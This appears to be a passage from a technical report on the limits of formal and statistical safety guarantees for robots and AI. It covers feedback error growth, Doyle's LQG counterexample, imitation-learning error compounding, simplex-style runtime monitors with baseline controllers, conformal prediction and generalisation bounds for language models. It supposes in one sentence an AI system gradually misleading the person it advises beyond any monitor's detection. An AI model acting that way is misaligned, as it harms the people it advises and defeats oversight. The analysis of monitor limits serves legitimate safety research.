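Verifiers commonly allow the probabilities to change during a run. In the usual reading, which *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) sets out, the environment selects a new distribution from the intervals each time the system visits a state. For some questions, this gives the same answer as keeping the probabilities fixed. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (2017) proves this for the probability of eventually reaching a given kind of state, and Suilen and colleagues give a similar result for decision processes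 whose intervals are independent of one another. The answers match because the future risk from a state does not depend on the past, so a distribution that is worst on one visit is worst on every visit.

These results don't cover "yes then no" because the worst value of p depends on which answer comes next. A modeller can add memory to the chain, with one state for "no answer yet" and another for "has just said yes", but the chain then has two separate intervals and no record that both describe the same person. The verifier returns 0.36 even if it holds each interval's value fixed. Deadlines can have a similar effect, since the worst distribution may depend on how many steps remain.

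If p reflects a settled habit of the resident, 0.25 is correct and 0.36 is needlessly pessimistic. If p drifts as the resident tires, only 0.36 is a valid upper bound. The robot's own behaviour may also influence the resident's answers. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which the guaranteed expected reward is 75 if the unknown probabilities cannot depend on the system's latest action, but only 55 if they can.

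Verifiers often ignore links between probabilities because handling them takes a lot of computation. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time when the sets are convex, as intervals are, and independent across states. With links between states, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. One alternative is a multi-environment decision process, which lists a finite number of complete models and assumes that one of them is true throughout. This keeps p the same for every answer, but the best policy may have to depend on the whole history, which provides evidence about which model is true.

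## Control theory on when feedback stops errors from growing

The coupling bound assumes the worst outcome as soon as model and world disagree, which is too pessimistic for many physical systems. A robot arm that stops a millimetre from its predicted position has not failed, and its sensors and motors may correct the error at the next step. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by measurement and correction, tracks the distance between two trajectories, so it can show when a gap closes and when a small one grows exponentially.

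### Grönwall's inequality

Suppose the model and the real system start in the same state and receive the same commands. The model error ε is now the largest difference between the predicted and the true rate of change, in metres per second for a moving robot. The sensitivity L limits how fast the dynamics can pull two nearby states apart: if they are a distance D apart, the gap widens at a rate of at most LD. With the model error added, D grows at a rate of at most LD + ε. Grönwall's inequality, which Thomas Grönwall published in 1919, turns this into a bound after time T:

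D ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

For ε = 0.01 and L = 1, with distance in metres and time in seconds, the bound is 1.7 centimetres at T = 1 and 220 metres at T = 10. Many systems stay well below the bound, but a system reaches it if it drifts away from its balance point at exactly this rate, roughly as a falling pole does.

Making the model more accurate extends the usable horizon only slightly. If an application tolerates a gap of 0.1, the bound is usable for 2.4 seconds at ε = 0.01, 4.6 seconds at ε = 0.001 and 11.5 seconds at ε = 10⁻⁶. Each tenfold reduction in ε adds about 2.3 seconds, whereas under the coupling bound it makes the usable horizon about ten times longer.

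Now suppose the dynamics pull nearby states together at a rate c. The gap D then grows at a rate of at most ε − cD, so it never exceeds ε/c. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the gap stays below 0.01.

The same split appears when time runs in steps. In this table the model adds a fresh error of one millimetre at each step, and the dynamics multiply whatever gap already exists by a fixed factor:

| Factor per step | Gap after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
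| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 138 m | over 10³⁹ m |

After ten steps the rows are still similar, so a short test can't reliably tell them apart.

### Contraction and input-to-state stability

A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially when they receive the same inputs. Input-to-state stability extends the idea to inputs that differ. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, use a strong version that combines the two. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two starting states x₁ and x₁′ and any two input sequences u and u′,

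‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ₊₁′‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t. The first term is the initial gap, which fades. Each term in the sum is the effect of one difference in input, which also fades. If the inputs never differ by more than ε, the whole sum is at most Cε/(1 − ρ). With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, this is 20ε after any number of steps.

When a model error acts on the system like an extra input, the same bound, Cε/(1 − ρ), limits its effect. The bound doubles when the error doubles, and it does not depend on the horizon. The guarantee therefore degrades gracefully, as long as the bound is smaller than the gap the application can tolerate.

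A verifier can use such a bound by proving a stricter specification. If a gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from a person's face and the gap between model and world is at most 2 centimetres, the verifier proves a clearance of at least 7 centimetres in the model. The 5-centimetre clearance is then guaranteed in the world, but only if C, ρ and ε are right for the real robot.

Few machines contract from every state. A walking robot, for example, recovers from a nudge but not from a hard shove. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) therefore define a local, probabilistic version of contraction. It applies only while the two sequences of actions stay within a set distance of each other, and it allows a small probability that random noise pushes the system into an unstable region anyway. An end-to-end bound has to include that probability. If the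 noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, the system will typically leave any bounded region eventually, so contraction inside the region can't support a guarantee with no time limit.

### Two components in a loop

A component that is stable by itself can become unstable in use, because its output may affect its later input through something else. For example, when a robot helping someone dress pulls on a sleeve, the person may lean away, and the robot then corrects for the lean.

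Let a component's gain be the largest possible ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input, measured over a whole run. Call the robot's gain g₁ and the person's g₂. If a disturbance of size s reaches the robot, the robot's total input z is at most s plus whatever returns around the loop, so z ≤ s + g₁g₂z. When g₁g₂ is below 1, rearranging gives

z ≤ s/(1 − g₁g₂).

The small-gain theorem bounds how much a feedback loop can amplify a disturbance when the product of the gains around the loop is less than 1. The bound is a factor of about 1.3 for gains of 0.5 and 0.5, and about 18 for gains of 0.9 and 1.05. If the product is 1 or more, the theorem gives no bound, but the loop may still be stable. The theorem uses only the sizes of the signals, so it doesn't account for a returning signal that opposes the disturbance and reduces it.

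The gains are themselves estimates. If the gain estimated at 1.05 is really 5% higher, the factor rises from 18 to 129. If it is 6% higher, the product exceeds 1 and there is no bound. If one of the gains estimated at 0.5 is 5% higher, the factor rises only from 1.33 to 1.36. Whether a modelling error is harmless therefore depends on both the component and the loop around it.

### Doyle's counterexample

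In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that two optimal components can form a loop with almost no tolerance for model error.

The linear quadratic regulator is a controller for systems with linear dynamics and a cost that adds up squared deviations and squared control effort. It measures the full state and responds in proportion to it. Control theorists have proved that it always has generous stability margins, meaning that the system stays stable even if the real machine differs from the model by a certain amount. If the system has a single motor, that motor can be any amount stronger than modelled, or weaker by up to half. The regulator also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees in the loop.

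Sensors rarely measure the full state, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and a running copy of the model. For Gaussian noise, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. If the model is exact, feeding the filter's estimate to the regulator also gives the lowest expected cost that any controller can achieve with those measurements. The combination is called a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

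Doyle's example has two state variables, one control input and one measurement. Let m be the strength of the real actuator relative to the modelled one, so m = 1 means a perfect model. The designer chooses a weight q for deviations in the cost, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. The regulator's gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the filter's gain is h = 2 + √(4 + σ). Doyle shows that the system can be stable only if

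1 + (1 − m)fh > 0 and f + h − 4 + 2(m − 1)fh > 0.

These conditions confine m to a range around 1, and the range shrinks as the gains grow:

| q and σ | Each gain | Unstable if the actuator is weaker by | Unstable if it is stronger by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Doyle points out that engineers had often treated lowering the weight on control effort, or assuming more disturbance, as a way to make a design less sensitive. In this example, both changes make the design more fragile. Doyle adds that it is also easy to construct examples with arbitrarily small margins in which the machine is stable without a controller.

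The components can fail when combined because each one's proof relies on an assumption that the other breaks. The proof of the regulator's margins assumes that it acts on the true state. The proof of the filter's optimality assumes that the model's prediction errors are random noise, unrelated to the control. When the model is exact, the filter accounts correctly for every control action, so its estimation error doesn't depend on what the regulator does. But if the actuator's strength is m, a control action u has the effect mu on the real machine and u in the filter's model. The difference, (m − 1)u, goes into the estimation error. The regulator then responds to the wrong estimate, and its response adds another error of the same kind. Both stability conditions multiply m − 1 by fh because the modelling error passes through both gains as it travels around the loop.

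Doyle's result means that optimality doesn't make an LQG regulator robust. Some are robust, but designers have to check the margins of each one. Doyle also proposed regaining robustness by designing the filter for fictitious extra noise, which makes it slightly worse at estimation. For guarantee-based proposals, Doyle's result implies that separate certificates for a perception system and a controller do not certify the two together.

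### The cost of an estimated model

A later result seems to contradict Doyle's. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) study what happens when a designer estimates the dynamics from data and then computes the optimal controller as if the estimate were exact. Let ε be the largest spectral-norm error in the estimated matrices. When ε is small enough, the long-run average cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant times ε². The theorem covers an infinite time horizon and also applies to systems that use a Kalman filter.

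The excess cost grows with the square of ε because the error in the controller is proportional to ε and the cost curve is flat near its minimum, at the optimal controller. A small error in the controller therefore raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that error. Halving ε cuts the excess cost to a quarter. Since the estimation error usually shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, the excess cost shrinks as 1/N.

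Both results are correct, because "small enough" depends on the system. In Doyle's example, the largest tolerable error shrinks towards zero as the gains grow, so no single threshold works for all systems. Mania and colleagues note that their result does not hold uniformly, and illustrate this with a system whose next state is x + εu. A model that rounds ε to zero is wrong by only ε, but the control u then has no effect in the model, so the designer can't compute a stabilising controller from it.

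The constants in the theorem are also very large. The version with a filter contains a factor Γ²⁶, where Γ is 1 plus the largest norm among several matrices. Under the theorem's scaling Γ is at least 2, so this factor alone is at least 67 million. Mania and colleagues preferred short formulas to tight ones, and the true cost may be far below the bound. The theorem shows how the cost scales, but a certifier could not use it to calculate a useful limit. Γ also depends on the real system, which the designer knows only through the estimate.

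Mania and colleagues compare this approach with an earlier robust controller by Sarah Dean and others, which allows for model error in its design. The robust controller's excess cost is proportional to ε, which is worse when errors are small, but the controller is guaranteed to keep the system stable at larger errors. It is often the better choice for a safety case, because a somewhat higher average cost matters less than a loss of stability.

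### Errors in a policy that copies an expert

Many robot policies come from imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The network's small mistakes act as disturbances to the system's input. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that these mistakes can grow exponentially even on a stable system, where one would expect them to fade.

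The assumptions look favourable to the learner. States and actions are continuous, and the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic. The system is stable in the strong sense defined above, both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The learner sees n demonstrations of H steps each, but does not know the dynamics and cannot practise or ask for more data. The learned policy must be smooth and use only the current state, and any randomness in it must not depend on the state.

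Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which a learner can reach an error of order εₙ on the expert's states. But when the learned policy runs by itself for H steps, its worst-case error is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴεₙ, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems with identical demonstrations, which show how the expert handles deviations in one direction but contain none in another. Let a be the strength of the learned policy's response to deviations in the other direction. If the policy copies the expert in the demonstrated direction, then for one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies a deviation in the other direction by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. This deviation shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in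 the second only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so any policy that copies the expert is unstable in at least one of the systems.

Both systems would be stable under a policy that did nothing. In the first, the interaction between the two directions damps the deviation, and in the second, the deviation shrinks by itself. But such a policy would not imitate the expert, and copying the expert in the demonstrated direction cancels the interaction that keeps the first system stable.

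The coupling bound does not help here, because total variation distance is too strict for continuous actions. If the expert moves a gripper by exactly 10 millimetres and the policy moves it by 10.001, the two never take the same action, so their total variation distance is 1. With discrete actions, a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time, and errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon. Rounding continuous actions to a grid is not enough by itself, because the rounding error can also compound. Cao and Xie show that the rounding error grows only polynomially if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly from state to state.

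Simchowitz and colleagues prove two further theorems. If the system may be unstable when left alone and has enough dimensions, the worst-case error grows as 2ᴴεₙ for every method that learns only from expert demonstrations. The error bound for plain imitation grows only in proportion to H if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

All of this depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. If the learned policy stabilises the real system, its error in operation is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's states, where L is now the policy's sensitivity to the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, that is a factor of 30 at any horizon. A designer with an accurate world model could reject every policy that fails to stabilise the model, which is an argument for the guarantee-based approach. Testing on held-out demonstrations can't replace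 this check. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on their hard case, the error on such data fell during training while the error in operation rose, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to use less feedback. In action chunking, a policy observes the system once, then plans and carries out several actions before observing it again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. The error in operation is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. During a chunk, the system damps its own deviations and the faulty policy cannot react to them. The required chunk length grows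 only logarithmically with the system's constants.

If the system is not stable by itself, Zhang and colleagues disturb the expert's actions in some demonstrations and record the expert's intended actions, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations. This requires smooth dynamics and an expert that can stabilise the system.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the success of chunking. It assumes only that the dynamics do not magnify differences in state or action, which is a weaker condition than contraction. Under this assumption, the errors of a policy that acts one step at a time can still grow as 2ᴴ over H steps, while chunks of length k reduce the growth to (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 100 steps, chunks of 10 lower the factor from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion,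 which is still useless as a guarantee, and chunks of 50 lower it to 2,601.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step using an observation from k steps earlier. Older states have had less time to drift from the training data, so predictions from them can be more reliable. On 90 simulated household tasks, the single-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, the chunked policy in 89.2% and the delayed policy in 94.0%. On a precise tool-hanging task, the figures were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%, so delay does not account for all of chunking's benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the rest to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays.

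These success rates do not show whether real tasks meet the stability condition. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the condition directly on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many states, Goyal added an error of the policy's typical size to one action, replayed the planned actions that followed, and measured how the gap from the undisturbed run changed over 24 steps. The gap shrank by at least half in only 0% to 6% of states and at least doubled in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and on where the states came from.

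Most of the growth came early. Goyal found that over the first eight steps, the gap clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states, and it tended to level off after that. Replanning at every step often stopped the growth but almost never made the gap shrink.

Goyal's criterion is strict, since a gap that shrinks by 2% per step is still at 62% of its original size after 24 steps and counts as in between. An error that grows and then levels off is less alarming than one that keeps growing. But each trial contained only one error. A working policy makes a new one at every step, and errors that level off without fading can still add up. The measurements do not support a small value of Cε/(1 − ρ) for these robots.

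According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), when the expert's recorded actions are noisy, the worst-case error of every method that learns only from recordings grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Checking again before every step

An operator can also divide a long task into short ones and measure the state again before each. In the Grönwall example with ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the gap could reach 220 after ten seconds. If a sensor measures the state once a second to within 0.01, the prediction is never off by more than 0.01e + 0.017, or about 0.044. The dynamics are as unstable as before, but each error grows for at most a second before the next measurement replaces the prediction. Measurement doesn't change the system's course, so a person or controller must still act when the prediction shows trouble ahead.

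The simplex design pairs an advanced controller, which may be an unverifiable neural network, with a simple, verified baseline controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, describes a version that treats the advanced controller as a black box. Before each step, a monitor uses the world model to look at least two steps ahead and check that the system will remain in a region from which the baseline controller can return it to safety. If the check succeeds, the advanced controller continues. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

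For example, suppose a delivery robot drives at up to 1 metre per second, decides what to do every tenth of a second, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It can travel up to 0.1 metres in one step and then needs up to 0.5 metres to stop. If its distance sensor is accurate to 0.05 metres, the monitor can allow another step whenever the measured distance to a wall is at least 0.65 metres. The robot can still stop in time after every permitted step, so by induction it never hits the wall, however long it drives and whatever the advanced controller does.

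Each check needs a prediction only 1.1 seconds ahead, which covers one step and the time to brake. A 1% error in the modelled speed amounts to 6 millimetres over the 0.6 metres travelled in that time, and a slightly larger margin can absorb it. The same 1% error could make a prediction of the robot's position an hour ahead wrong by 36 metres.

A chain of short guarantees can cover a long deployment if the limits on model and sensor error always hold. This answers the critic Andrew Dickson, quoted in the essay, who expects guarantees to cover only short periods at best. If the error limits hold only with high probability, the risk accumulates. With ten checks a second and a one in 100 million chance that each check is wrong, the union bound gives a failure probability of up to 0.9% per day. An advanced controller that works fastest near the edge of the recoverable region will spend much of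 its time there, where a small error in locating the edge does the most harm. The baseline controller acts on estimates of the state, so Doyle's result applies to it too, and its proof has to cover the estimator and the controller together.

The design also needs a safe state and a short way back to it. A delivery robot is safe once it has stopped, but a dressing robot may not be if it stops while the person's arm is twisted in a sleeve. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its baseline controller has to be able to reach a runway, and each check has to look ahead for as long as that takes. The horizon of the proof is one step plus the recovery time, so a longer recovery gives model errors more time to grow.

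A baseline controller cannot undo an irreversible action, such as publishing a dangerous DNA sequence or revealing a secret, so there is no recovery time to add. The check would have to prove that the action will never cause harm, which requires the long time horizon that the design was meant to avoid.

Social settings often lack a measurable safe state as well. If a system gradually misleads the person it advises, no sensor reading shows when the damage becomes permanent. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a related limit, describing guaranteed safe AI as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains. Even there, shutdown may not be safe, because people depend on the electricity and deliveries.

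## Statistical guarantees and the data they need

The theorems on chains and feedback loops take an error as given, such as a total variation distance at every state, the gain of a loop, or the accuracy of a distance sensor. For a component that learns from data, this figure usually has to be estimated from samples, which adds its own error. The number of samples needed depends mostly on how rare the failure is and whether the samples are independent.

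### Confidence and precision

A probably approximately correct (PAC) statement has two error terms, ε and δ. It guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that an estimate is within ε of the truth. Suppose a robot's camera misses the resident's hand in 2% of test images. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the true rate lies between 1% and 3%, unless the test images are among the 5% of samples that put the estimate off by more than one percentage point.

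Hoeffding's inequality supplies the sample size. The average of n independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, misses the true mean by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Now suppose the robot has a camera, a motion predictor and a gripper controller, and an engineer wants to know the sum of their three failure rates to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. By the union bound, it is enough to give each component a third of ε and a third of δ:

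| Error ε | Confidence parameter δ | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.05/3 | 23,900 |
| 0.01/3 | 0.05 | 166,000 |
| 0.01/3 | 0.05/3 | 215,000 |

Extra confidence adds little to the sample size because δ appears only inside a logarithm, but dividing ε by three multiplies the sample size by nine. Three separate samples of 215,000 come to about 646,000, 35 times what a direct test of the assembled robot would need for the same ε and δ. Testing by parts still makes sense if the parts are much cheaper to test, if a proof replaces some of the sampling, or if engineers can reuse a component's results in other machines.

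### Trials without a failure

Hoeffding's inequality covers failure rates near one half, where samples vary most. Showing that failures are rare takes far fewer trials than the inequality requires, if no trial fails. If the failure rate is p or more, then n independent trials all succeed with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about n = 3/p. So 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A test planned to allow one failure needs about 4.7/p trials.

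The rule becomes impractical for very rare harms. To show that a dressing robot injures someone less than once in a million attempts, an operator needs three million attempts without an injury. A thousand robots that each dress someone twice a day would take just over four years, and a change to the software would restart the count. At one in a billion, the same fleet would take four thousand years. An aircraft type makes about a thousand test flights before certification, which by this rule alone can show only that its failure rate is below 0.3% per flight. The rule cannot be applied to a harm that could happen only once, such as the release of a deadly pathogen, because there is no series of trials to run.

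A cautious end-to-end bound also adds the confidence parameter δ to the other terms, because a false statistical bound puts no limit on the real rate. With a certificate for p = 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, the total is then about 5%. Lowering δ to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many trials, but even the original number was infeasible.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, adds a margin of error to the output of any predictor, however opaque. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

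1. Train the predictor and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on n fresh calibration examples and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and pick the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses.
4. Use that error as the margin on both sides of the next prediction.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, the rank is 90. If the 90th smallest error in predicting the position of a resident's hand is 3 centimetres, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 3 centimetres, and it contains the true position with probability at least 90%.

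The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) defines as data whose joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the intervals will be wide.

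High coverage again needs a lot of data. For 99% coverage from fewer than 99 examples, the required rank is higher than the number of examples, so the interval is infinite and the guarantee holds trivially. A finite interval with a miss rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 examples.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) distinguishes this marginal coverage from coverage given the calibration set actually drawn. With 99 examples, the true coverage of a particular margin typically varies by about three percentage points around 90%. A PAC (probably approximately correct) version limits the risk that coverage falls below the target, but it requires a wider margin.

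The coverage guarantee also averages over new cases. The interval could always be right for nine residents out of ten and always wrong for the tenth, who has a tremor. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each kind of case separately when the data may follow any continuous distribution.

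### When new data differ from calibration data

When only the new case comes from a different distribution, the coupling argument applies, and coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. A target of 99.99% with a distance of 0.01 leaves a guarantee of 98.99%, and a stricter target could not raise it above 99%.

Barber and colleagues prove a bound that also covers drift during calibration. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and its distribution after example i and the new case change places. The user fixes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example in advance. Coverage then falls by at most

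Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

For independent data, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new case. Suppose that distance grows by 0.0001 for every example further back in time. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the bound allows coverage to fall by 10 percentage points. If each example instead has 1% less weight than the one after it, the bound allows a fall of only 2 points. This weighting protects against drift but makes low failure rates harder to certify, because the weights add up to no more than 99 and the method therefore can't produce a finite interval for any coverage above 99%.

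Barber and colleagues tested both methods on records of electricity use in Australia. The ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it. But nobody can measure the distance to a case that has not yet happened, so anyone who relies on the weighted bound is assuming that the drift is slow.

### Steps and whole trajectories

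Coverage of 90% at each of 100 steps barely constrains the coverage of the whole run. If all the misses fall in one run out of ten, 90% of runs stay within their intervals from start to finish. If misses are independent, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of runs do, or about 0.003%. Independent misses occur in online conformal prediction, where calibration continues as new data arrive; *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* mentions a 2002 proof that errors in this setting are independent across steps.

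One remedy is to raise the coverage at every step until the union bound gives a useful total. For 95% coverage of the whole run, each step needs 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration runs. Another method needs fewer runs. It gives each run a single score, such as its largest error at any step, and applies conformal prediction to the scores, so 19 runs can be enough for 95% coverage. This works even though the steps within a run depend on one another, because independent runs are exchangeable. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores each run by its accumulated violation of the specification.

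The same distinction applies to language models. *C-GRPO* (2026) points out that conformal validity requires scores to be exchangeable across examples, which symmetry among the answers sampled for one example doesn't ensure. Its argument holds for only one checkpoint of the model at a time, so further training requires a new calibration.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as agents, systems that plan, call tools and act over many steps. In runs of up to 50 steps, errors at different steps were linked, so a correct confidence figure for each step does not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averages over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

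### Vacuous bounds for neural networks

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a trained model may do on new data than on its training data. Classical bounds apply to every network of a given architecture at once. They often use the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the architecture can label in every possible way. For networks with more parameters than training examples, the resulting limit on the error rate exceeds 1.

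Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, illustrate this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 55,000 training images, 72 units in the first layer are enough to make the classical bound vacuous. Earlier experiments by Zhang and others showed that the same networks and training method that generalise well on real images can also fit random labels almost perfectly. No bound based on architecture alone could work, because it would also have to cover networks that had only memorised random labels.

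Dziugaite and Roy used a PAC-Bayes bound instead. Before looking at the data, they chose a distribution P over the network's weights. After training, they built a second distribution Q, a cloud of weights around the trained ones, and made it as wide as they could without raising the training error much. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the data moved them from P. When the training error is close to zero, the true error exceeds it by at most about

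(KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1)

for m training examples. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 and the full bound on the error was 16.1%. Across their networks the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%, for actual errors of about 3%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was 135%.

These bounds are loose, and they cover a network that draws its weights at random from Q each time. A simple test on held-out images gave an upper bound of about 3%, so the held-out test is better for a certificate. The PAC-Bayes result is valuable for explaining why such large networks generalise at all.

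The same problem arose at a larger scale with language models. Researchers measure their loss in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one, and a loss of 4 bits corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of 1/16. A bound on this loss is vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained useful bounds by compressing models drastically, because a model with a short description has less room to memorise. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that those compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. Its own bound counts each token as a data point, whereas the earlier bound counted each document as one. With 1.2 trillion data points, the models only needed their weights rounded to two bits each to get a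 non-vacuous bound.

| Model | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Random guessing | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 type, uncompressed | 70.76 | 15.62 | *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* |
| GPT-2 type, drastically compressed | 12.12 | 15.62 | *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* |
| LLaMA2-7B, two-bit weights | 4.28 | 14.97 | Lotfi and colleagues |
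| LLaMA2-70B, two-bit weights | 6.39 | 14.97 | Lotfi and colleagues |

In this table the larger LLaMA2 model has the weaker guarantee because its description is longer. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that larger models get stronger guarantees when developers increase the training data in proportion to model size. The number of parameters per training token then stays constant, and as the model grows, its loss varies less from token to token and rounding its weights degrades it less. Even so, in their typical case the bound on the gap between training and test loss is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), nearly as large as the training loss of about 2.

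Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also bounded accuracy, which is closer to usefulness. They studied a model with 4 billion parameters trained on automatically checked answers, and compressed the changes from training into a description nearly 15,000 times shorter than usual. The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy. In their formula, a 5,000-bit description and 450,000 training problems give a penalty of about 7 points. Nobody has yet shown that such compression works for the much larger models in commercial use.

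Other recent bounds remain sensitive to the amount of data. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small with 200,000 calibration samples, just below the level of guessing. With 32,000 samples, the bound is 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is above that level.

### Average loss and safety

All of these bounds limit an average over data like the training data. An assistant that gives lethal medical advice once in a million questions loses 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy. The bounds also don't cover someone who searches for the question that triggers that advice, because that person does not draw questions at random. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if deployment tasks come from a different distribution, unless someone supplies labelled examples from it.

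Token bounds are also restricted to contexts that occurred in the data. Lotfi and colleagues bound the loss on fresh next tokens in those contexts, and their theorem does not cover new ones, although the loss it bounds closely tracks performance on other tasks.

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues holds for any bounded reward, so a harm score could replace accuracy. But even if no harm occurred in training, a penalty of 7 points would certify only that harm occurs in at most 7% of cases. A formula like Dziugaite and Roy's, which is tighter near zero, would lower that bound to somewhat under 1%, which is still far too high for most safety specifications.

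### A cautious choice among theories

Sampling only counts trials, whereas a Bayesian method can also learn from the structure of the data by comparing theories of how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to bound the probability that a proposed action causes harm. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. Each starts with a prior probability, which is updated on the data to give a posterior probability, and each predicts how likely the action is to cause harm.

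Suppose a sleeve has stopped moving, and a dressing robot considers pulling harder:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the robot pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloth has bunched up | 90% | 0.1% |
| The sleeve has caught on a bandage | 9% | 1% |
| The sleeve has caught on a drip line | 1% | 50% |

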